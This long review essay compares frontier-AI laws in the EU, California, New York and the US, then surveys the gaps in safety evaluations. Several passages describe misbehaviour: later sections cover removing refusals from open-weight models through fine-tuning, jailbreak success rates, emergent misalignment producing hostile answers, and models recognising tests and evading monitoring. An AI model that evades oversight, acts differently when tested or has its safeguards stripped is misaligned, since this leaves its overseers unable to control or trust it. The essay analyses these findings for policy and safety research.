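Section 1426 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also exempts academic AI research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium. A university is less likely than a large company to train a model above New York's threshold, so this exception probably excludes little for now.

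The EU regulates open-source models more lightly but does not fully exempt them. Article 53(2) frees their developers from certain documentation duties if the licence lets anyone access, use, change and share the model. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the Commission's guidelines deny this relief to developers that make money from the model, whether by charging for commercial use or by collecting users' personal data in return for access. Collecting data is allowed if the data are used only for security.

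The relief doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most powerful general-purpose models. A powerful open-weight model is therefore subject to the same safety duties as a closed one. Lawmakers again wanted to avoid hampering innovation, and this limit keeps the resulting loss of safety fairly small. Constantino and van der Linden object that the meaning of "free and open source licences" is unclear, which makes it hard for some developers to know whether they qualify.

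### Limits on computing power and revenue

The EU has two thresholds based on the computation used in training. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ operations, Article 51(2) presumes that the model has systemic risk, and the developer must assess and reduce that risk. The developer of a model below this second threshold does not have these duties unless the Commission classifies the model as having systemic risk.

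California and New York set their limit ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) also requires a "frontier model" to be a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model trained only on genetic data would fall outside both state laws, however much computing power its training used.

Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Danger is harder to estimate in advance, and a developer has an incentive to understate it. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and consider whether developers can tell early on that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check.

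Computing power is only a rough measure of danger. A well-designed model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations may be more capable than a poor one trained with 2 × 10²⁶, but only the second would count as a frontier model in California. The yearly review lets the state correct an outdated limit, though only the legislature can change the statute.

Both states reserve most duties for "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had over $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A company with less revenue that trains a frontier model must still publish basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to publish a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments or report on internal use.

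California exempted companies with lower revenue from most of its AI safety law to spare smaller companies the cost of complying. But revenue is a poor measure of what an AI company can afford, since a start-up may raise billions of dollars from investors before it sells anything. Such a company could train one of the world's most capable models and remain exempt for a year or more.

New York originally used computing power to decide which developers were large, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The amendment replaced that test with California's revenue limit. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's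 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Matching California simplifies compliance for companies, but it also means the two states' laws have the same gaps.

### Which catastrophes count

California and New York use the same definition of catastrophic risk, and the casualty and damage figures are only part of it. The harm must also come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

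1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
3. It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The oversight condition in the second item might exclude an attack on a power grid if a criminal gang directs the model through it step by step, because the model then arguably acts under meaningful human supervision. This could be so even if the attack caused more than $1 billion of damage and the gang couldn't have carried it out without the model. A developer may well include such attacks in its framework, as OpenAI, Google and Meta do, but the definition doesn't clearly require it.

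Mass manipulation and harms that accumulate over many incidents are also missing. New York's law doesn't count a fall in share prices as property damage (section 1423), so a model that set off a stock market crash might not meet the financial test. The EU's idea of systemic risk is wider and includes risks to fundamental rights.

In its findings, the California legislature called for "targeted interventions" that weigh the benefits of AI against material risks. A short list of covered risks gives companies a clear duty, but if the list is based on today's best-known dangers, regulators could lack authority over new ones.

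Both definitions leave out risks from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model. This condition avoids a weakness of company frameworks, because a developer can't use the exclusion to excuse dangerous answers that a rival's chatbot also gives.

### When someone changes a released model

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model, for example a company that downloads one and trains it further, becomes the provider of a new model and is responsible for it if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that this will happen only in exceptional circumstances.

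Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model whose training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations. This is above the limit of 10²⁵, so the developer has the duties for systemic risk. A start-up then downloads the model and uses another 3 × 10²² operations to train it on records of past break-ins, so that it gets better at hacking.

The limit is one third of the original computing power, or 10²⁵ operations. The start-up has used 0.1% of the original amount and would have to use more than 333 times as much to cross the limit. It therefore does not become a provider of a general-purpose model and has none of a provider's duties, although other parts of the Act may apply to the product it sells.

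If the start-up can't estimate how much computing power the original model took, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or one third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. For the hacking model, this gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, still roughly 110 times what the start-up used.

According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a modifier that crosses the one-third limit has duties only for the modification. The limit doesn't apply to the original developer, whose further training always counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer can't avoid its duties by calling an update a new model.

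The Commission's reason is innovation, since many businesses adapt general-purpose models for ordinary purposes such as customer service, and few could carry out a full safety assessment each time. But computing power measures the work that went into a change rather than its effect. A short training run that removes a model's refusals may add more risk than a much longer one that improves its Finnish.

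The rule is also most lenient for the largest models, because the limit rises with the size of the original. In the example, the start-up could use almost 10²⁵ operations without becoming a provider, which is nearly enough to put a newly trained model in the systemic-risk class. The Commission has some room to correct this, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But a company that stays far below the figure would reasonably assume it has no new duties.

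California's and New York's laws have no equivalent of the one-third rule. They define a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, a threshold amount of computing power to train a model. The total includes the original training and any later changes the developer makes. A person who downloads a frontier model and alters it with little computing power would therefore probably not qualify, and neither law clearly makes anyone responsible for the altered version.

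### Models that stay inside the company

Both state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. A large developer must still explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively internally", and every three months it must send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks.

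A developer can propose a different schedule if it is reasonable. New York has to agree to the change, but in California the developer only has to notify the Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are confidential in both states. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements while revising the bill. Trade secrets and security are good reasons to limit access, but outside researchers can't check whether confidential summaries are accurate.

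Kwon and Casper compared how well the wording of four texts covers internal deployment: the AI Act with its Code of Practice, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill two US senators introduced in September 2025. They found three gaps, which they trace to lawmakers' habit of treating AI like an ordinary product that a company develops and then sells.

The first gap is unclear scope. Neither state defines "extensive" internal use, so a company could run a model in-house for months and claim it was still experimenting. New York's law also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. That includes almost any model sold nationally, but not one that a company trains and uses only at its California offices. The federal bill would ban developers that don't comply from deploying a model, but it defines deployment as release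 outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not apply to a model used only in-house.

The EU AI Act is harder to interpret. Article 2(1)(a) covers general-purpose models that a company places on the market, which seems to leave out internal ones. But Recital 97 counts a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which under Article 3(11) can be for the provider's "own use". Companies normally connect internal models to tools and other software, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act covers most internal models in regular use, a reading that is plausible but untested.

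The second gap is that assessments are periodic, while internal models can change every day. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it on company code and connects it to new tools in February. By March the model may be considerably more capable, but if the company judged each change too small to matter, it would not have had to disclose any of them. The EU's Code improves on this by tying reassessment to changes in a model's abilities or tools rather than to dates, but the developer still judges whether a change is important enough to require one.

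The third gap is that regulators may not know an internal model exists, whereas users, journalists and rival companies examine a public one. The federal bill would let officials request code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know whom to ask. New York partly addresses this by requiring large developers to register and renew their registration every two years, but the register does not identify their internal models.

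Kwon and Casper argue that European regulators would see only a general description of a company's safety process for a purely internal model, plus reports of serious incidents. The more detailed Model Report is due only when a company places a model on the market. But they also read Recital 97 as saying that building a model into an internal system can count as placing it on the market, in which case the detailed report would seem to be due as well. If regulators accept that reading, the information gap in Europe would be smaller than Kwon and Casper suggest. If they reject it, the scope gap would be larger.

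The study is based on legal texts, so it supports the claim that outsiders have few ways to examine internal models. It doesn't count those models or measure the harm they cause. It also doesn't claim that all the gaps are mistakes. Clear lines are hard to draw when one model is both a research project and a working tool, and inspectors could leak valuable secrets. But Kwon and Casper point out that nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators already inspect confidential work before anything reaches the public.

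### The unpublished US testing framework

The federal scheme is the hardest to assess because the White House has kept the text private. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government would test advanced models before release. Officials previewed the framework to large AI companies on August 4. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models it covers.

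Most of what is known about the White House's AI framework comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define those capabilities or risks. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the order's threshold for covered models is classified and that officials share it with developers only "as appropriate". Secrecy may stop attackers from learning which hacking abilities worry the government most, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether a particular model is exempt.

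News organisations agree that the framework exempts open-weight models but describe the exemption differently. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) wrote in POLITICO's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that it covers open models generally. Ramkumar (2026), in The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, described an exemption for open models made by US companies. The difference may have little practical effect, because the Journal also reported that only makers of closed US models would submit them for testing, which would leave Chinese open models untested on either account.

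Supporters of the exemption say open models need different treatment. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) argues that open and closed models differ in their lifecycles and security properties, so identical rules would add paperwork without providing equal protection. The administration also wants to avoid burdens that might help China overtake the United States. Critics reply that the exemption covers the models that worry Washington most, which Fortune (2026) identifies as those of the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

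That criticism expects too much of a voluntary scheme. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models, whose developers have little reason to seek the US government's approval. But this doesn't explain the exemption for American open models. A US company could submit one for testing before publishing the weights, when a test would be most useful because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

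The framework also seems to leave out most of the period before release, including training and earlier internal use. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, by which time staff may have worked with them for months. The government then has up to 30 days to review a model, during which the company limits employee access to it.

The government can still restrict a model that the framework excludes. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now need approval in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.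 If that is right, the effective scope of US oversight depends on what officials decide about each model, and outsiders would learn little about that scope even if the White House published the framework.

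## What evaluations leave untested

A framework or law can cover a danger that nobody tests well. The most widely used public benchmarks contain very few questions about weapons, hacking or loss of control, and the developers of most AI agents publish no safety results. Even a thorough test applies only to the model version and conditions that the testers chose.

### What benchmark questions cover

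A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by 13 capabilities and nine propensities from the EU's Code of Practice. Capabilities are things a model can do, such as attack a computer network, and propensities are things it tends to do, such as make up facts.

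The researchers first read public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. They picked five that might be relevant to the Code. The largest was MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and the others covered social bias, common falsehoods, common sense and difficult reasoning. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of hard questions written by experts, to see whether it matched the Code better.

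Experts then labelled a sample of 597 questions with every category that each question tested, and three language models labelled the same sample. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. The researchers used it to label the full set.

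The table gives the number of questions in each category and the category's average share across the six benchmarks. Averaging across benchmarks keeps MMLU, which supplied 59% of the questions, from dominating the results. The shares total more than 100% because one question can have several labels.

| Category | Questions | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| Making up facts | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
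| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Using abilities in harmful ways | 1,857 | 12.4% |
| Handling images, sound and other media | 9,502 | 7.9% |
| Long-term planning | 851 | 3.0% |
| Manipulating or deceiving people | 642 | 0.9% |
| Lawlessness | 1,353 | 0.8% |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 | 0.23% |
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 | 0.16% |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 | 0.15% |
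| Using tools and computers | 191 | 0.14% |
| Learning new tasks | 169 | 0.13% |
| Resisting control or seeking power | 15 | 0.10% |
| Cyberattacks | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 | 0.004% |
| Acting autonomously | 5 | 0.002% |

The remaining five categories had no questions at all. They were evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automating AI research, colluding with other AI systems, and conflict or poor coordination between AI systems. (Elsewhere in the paper a few totals differ, by about 3% at most.)

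The choice of benchmarks explains part of this imbalance. The researchers' survey showed that OpenAI and Anthropic also used a specialised biology test, but it was not among the six benchmarks. The researchers also knew that companies commission confidential tests from outside groups such as METR. Their selection is fair for comparing the Code with the evidence that companies commonly publish. But the 17 weapons questions come from only six general benchmarks, so the figure greatly understates the industry's weapons-related testing.

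Some of the labels are also doubtful. Gemini labelled 88,648 MMLU questions as tests of making up facts, mostly because a wrong answer to any factual question would qualify. It labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of harmful use, although these are academic questions. It labelled the same number as tests of making up facts, so it probably applied the two labels together routinely.

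The zeros are more believable, since exam questions are an unlikely way to test whether a model evades its overseers. But the check against human experts adds little support for them. Gemini found weapons questions so rarely that a random sample of 597 questions would contain about 0.05 of them on average, so the agreement scores mostly reflect the common categories.

Prandi and colleagues also grouped the categories under the Code's four systemic risks. By their count, 88.2% of questions bear on harmful manipulation, 1.7% on weapons, 0.8% on cyberattacks and 0.4% on loss of control. The first figure is misleading because nearly all the questions it counts are about false facts and bias. Only 0.3% of questions test manipulation directly. The loss-of-control figure is also inflated, because 813 of its 844 questions concern misalignment, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories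 from philosophy exams. The other 31 are about the behaviour of a model that might escape control.

### Whether newer tests fill the gaps

Public tests now cover all four systemic risks. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, including a group on loss of control. They chose the benchmarks for these risks, so their much smaller set of questions covers the risks better than the nearly 200,000 in the earlier study.

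They also asked each question in its original form, in versions altered in four ways that should preserve the harm, and in a longer simulated work setting with documents and earlier conversation. They left the original form out of the final score because a model might have seen the published question in training. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted a model's worst response to each item instead of its average. A developer that tests each request in a single wording could therefore miss many failures.

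Developers have begun to fill some of the five empty categories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on whether the model evades monitoring and on unintended communication between agents, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes tests of AI self-improvement. In its summer index, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with solid evaluations of autonomous research and of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend.

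Evaluations cover self-replication and groups of AI systems even less. OpenAI's framework sets no threshold for self-replication. One test covers unintended contact between agents, but agents could also collude through channels their developer meant them to use. Most of the new tests belong to the companies that build the models, so outsiders can rerun few of them. Emmerson and colleagues publish their code and data but acknowledge that some harms may be weakly represented or absent.

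### Agents with no published safety results

An agent needs its own safety tests because its scaffold also affects what it does. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents. They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. They could document outside testing for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Four agents had their own system card.

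The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Information was missing for 66% of the entries on agents for business workflows, 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat assistants. The browser agents were also among the most autonomous. For example, Perplexity's Comet gives the user little chance to step in during a task, and the researchers found no safety evaluation specific to Comet and no outside testing.

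Nearly all of the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, and the developers of those models do publish tests. These tests help, but different companies often build different parts of an agent. HubSpot, a business software company, lets customers set up agents on its platform using OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of these agents, and the customers who set them up have no way to inspect the model. A business that relies only on the model's system card may know nothing about how its finished agent behaves with access to its customer records.

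The index describes agents as of the end of 2025, and its researchers ran no tests. A missing entry means they found no public information, so a company may have tested its agent privately. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and four offered substantive comments. The index also leaves out specialised agents and agents that companies use only internally, which the researchers consider much more opaque.

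Counts like these can show where published tests are missing, but not whether an agent is dangerous. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, and Manus had information in just one, yet both are among the eight agents with known security incidents or reported concerns. Researchers may have examined popular agents more closely, so an agent with no known incidents or concerns could just have received less scrutiny.

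### The limits of a system card

A system card's results depend on which version of the model the developer tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations can apply for access to Mythos for beneficial work in those areas. So a low rate of harmful answers from Fable doesn't show that Mythos would refuse the same requests.

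Safeguards can also change during testing. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and tested versions with the same trained parameters but different safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with its external filters switched off rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full public safeguards refused throughout.

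The first result alone would make the public model look dangerous, while the last alone would not show that the model had depended almost entirely on its filters. SecureBio found this weakness because OpenAI let it test with the filters off. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings after four days and its final report after 18 days, so it had little time to look for slower or rarer failures.

Results also depend on the language, length and tools used in the test. A refusal rate measured on short English questions may not hold for a long conversation in Bengali, and a model that fails a task in one hour without internet access may succeed in ten hours with it. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra partly covers length, since it includes tests of attempts to get around safeguards both in fixed prompts and over several turns of conversation.

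The section on internal use takes up less than one of that card's more than 70 pages. About five pages elsewhere cover a simulation of how the model might misbehave in OpenAI's own coding work, so a reader who checks only the internal-use section will miss most of the card's evidence on the subject.

The table compares the scope of two cards from November 2026. The Anthropic entries draw partly on a commentary, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

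| Area | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 | Anthropic, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Two models, Astra and Sol | One model with two sets of safeguards |
| Biological weapons | Tests for both the High and the Critical threshold | Tests under the company's scaling policy |
| Cyberattacks | Tests for Critical, no separate section for High | Tests, although the policy sets no threshold |
| Automated AI research | Tests for High, no separate section for Critical | Assessment of autonomy, with an outside report by METR |
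| Influence campaigns | Outside the tracked categories | Tests of malicious campaigns |

The missing sections in OpenAI's card may be justified. A developer that already treats a model as High in cybersecurity does not need to test for High again, and a model that falls short of High in self-improvement cannot have reached Critical. The omission in the last row more clearly follows from OpenAI's framework, since the company no longer tracks persuasion. Anthropic's card, by contrast, covers cyberattacks and influence campaigns even though the company's policy has no threshold for either.

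Models' growing ability to recognise tests is a further limit on evaluations. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that Mythos 5.2 recognised its automated behavioural tests. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic found evidence linking awareness of being tested to a particular choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that the model's card barely estimates how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

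That objection matters because readers can't tell from the 43% figure alone how to adjust the other results. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would, or it might take a risky action that it would avoid if the stakes were real. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a figure that weakens confidence in its own tests. To make the figure useful, Anthropic would need to compare the model's behaviour with and without awareness of being tested.

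### What field-wide assessments set aside

Reports on the whole field also have exclusions. The World Internet Conference's report and the United Nations' scientific panel both leave out military AI, so a reader could conclude that experts found little to worry about there, when they did not assess it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only general-purpose systems and "emerging risks" linked to the most capable of them, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Software built only to recognise military targets would fall outside that scope. Bengio and colleagues also make no specific policy recommendations, so they do not advise governments on which exclusions to remove.

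The Future of Life Institute briefly addressed military use in its summer index, recommending that Anthropic establish stronger safeguards for it. That advice concerns how one company handles its customers and does not replace an assessment of what armed forces do with AI.

Readers may also miss scope statements. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their dashboard of risk scores and fill in a questionnaire. Twenty agreed that they understood what a score represented, but only ten agreed that they understood what it did not represent. This was a small convenience sample, and the participants rated their own understanding. Even so, the result suggests that listing limitations at the end of a report may do little to change how people read the headline score.

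### A network test that errs in both directions

One realistic exercise can reveal more about a model's hacking ability than thousands of exam questions, but what people can conclude from it still depends on its conditions. Zero Energy is the hardest simulated company network that the UK government's AI Security Institute uses to test advanced models. It has stronger security controls than the network the institute used in April 2026, and its designers did not plant a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help.

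GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

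Two of the conditions made the task easier than a real attack on a well-run company. No security team was watching the network, whereas a real one might notice an intruder within five hours and cut off its access. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, its failures show that the extra access alone was not enough to break in, but the newer models may still have needed it to succeed.

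The AI Security Institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its test overstates the risk from members of the public using the ordinary version. The institute cautions that its results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. But a thief who had stolen the model, or an employee with access to an unguarded copy, would realistically face no safeguards, so a test with safeguards on would understate the danger from those people.

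Other conditions probably led the test to understate the risk. The models worked alone, but a criminal group could add human expertise whenever a model got stuck. The network was well secured, and many real companies have weaker defences. The quickest run cost $50, so an attacker could afford to try hundreds of targets and would need only a few attacks to succeed.

The test was also too easy to measure the limit of what these models can do. A model that succeeds in every completed run has shown a minimum level of ability, but a much stronger model would get the same score. The institute would need a harder network to tell them apart.

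Nobody can tell whether the test overstates or understates the risk overall, because the size of each condition's effect is unknown and some effects depend on the attacker. The institute could measure two of them directly by correcting the starting access and repeating the runs with a security team on duty. For now, the result is strong evidence that the models can break into a fairly secure network that nobody is defending, and weaker evidence that they can break into a company whose staff are watching for attacks.

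## Experiments on open-weight and modified models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so the version someone misuses may differ greatly from the one its developer tested. If the model scored low in testing only because it refused to share dangerous knowledge, the score is almost worthless as evidence of safety. A low score is better evidence when the model lacks the skill, though a group with enough computing power may still be able to train the skill in.

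### What further training changes

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which determine how likely it is to produce each next word. Developers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives it most of its knowledge. They then use a much smaller set of examples and exercises to teach it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. Outsiders who fine-tune a released model, meaning they train it further, adjust the same parameters in the same way.

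A model learns to refuse late in training, and refusal training mostly leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so if somebody later trains the refusals away, the model can usually give the answers it used to withhold. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI therefore object to the common practice of judging an open model by how often its released version refuses. They note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

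Refusals matter more in open models, because safeguards on a developer's servers do not protect downloaded copies. Yet anyone with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Some open models can be misused with little or no modification. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI) released in June 2026, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic staff tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same techniques failed against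 Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, and could train an existing model further but not build one of that quality from scratch.

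The researchers first trained a copy of the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general tests stayed about the same. They then trained copies to be as capable as possible at biology using a web browser, and at hacking using a browser and a command line.

In biology, the released model's results poorly predicted what the altered model could do. On a test that requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, human experts score about 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the experts. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had built a set of training examples for that skill.

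The researchers also trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" hacking challenges, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. In contrast to the earlier results, its score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, no model they tried succeeded without hints.

The released model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals could not uncover any hidden ability. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as misjudging time limits or giving up on a promising approach too early. Repeated attempts would have improved its results only slowly. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded group searching published code for flaws could afford that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would probably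 get caught.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold in either area. OpenAI had already rated its closed o3 model below High. The altered model did about as well as o3 on four biology tests run with SecureBio, and worse on most of OpenAI's own tests.

This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but it does not establish the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and contained no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. They also gave the model only basic tools, and did not try training it on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. They did not test self-improvement because they thought the model was far from the threshold. The finding also reflects the tools and training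 methods available at the time. An attacker in December 2026 can use the same 2025 weights with better ones.

### Bad behaviour that nobody trained for

A company that fine-tunes a model for an ordinary purpose can also make it less safe by accident. The best-known evidence is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that were not disclosed to the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as claims that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

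A control experiment suggests that the apparent intent behind the training examples mattered, not just the flawed code. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the trained model did not start misbehaving more broadly.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in small open-weight models. Models trained on other narrow subjects, including bad medical advice, gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Betley and colleagues reported rates as high as 50% for some models when they published their work in *Nature* in 2026.

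Researchers chose these questions to bring out the problem, so the rates do not indicate how often an ordinary user would encounter it. But the results show that a developer's tests of a model's behavior may no longer apply after a small amount of training on an unrelated subject. A business that fine-tunes an open model would need to repeat those tests, but under the EU's one-third rule it would rarely become legally responsible as the provider of the altered model.

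### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If refusals are easy to remove, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning dangerous material. The evidence for this method is mixed.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had filtered material useful for biological weapons. They attacked the filtered models by training them on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining, and they lost no measurable ability in other subjects. But they could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt or came from a search tool.

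OpenAI tried a weaker version with gpt-oss. It reused an existing filter for weapons-related text and roughly halved the data from several biology sources. To test the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had kept the full amount of biology data. They trained the refusals out of both and found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data had made no clear difference.

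The two results are compatible. A model trained on half the documents about a subject can still learn most of the facts, so a developer probably has to remove nearly all the documents for filtering to work. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small by current standards. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the general biology that the filter leaves in.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

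The Beijing company Moonshot AI tried filtering on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026, publishing the weights on November 4. During training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both before the open release but kept ordinary coding tasks.

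It then measured the effect with an in-house test on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
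|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

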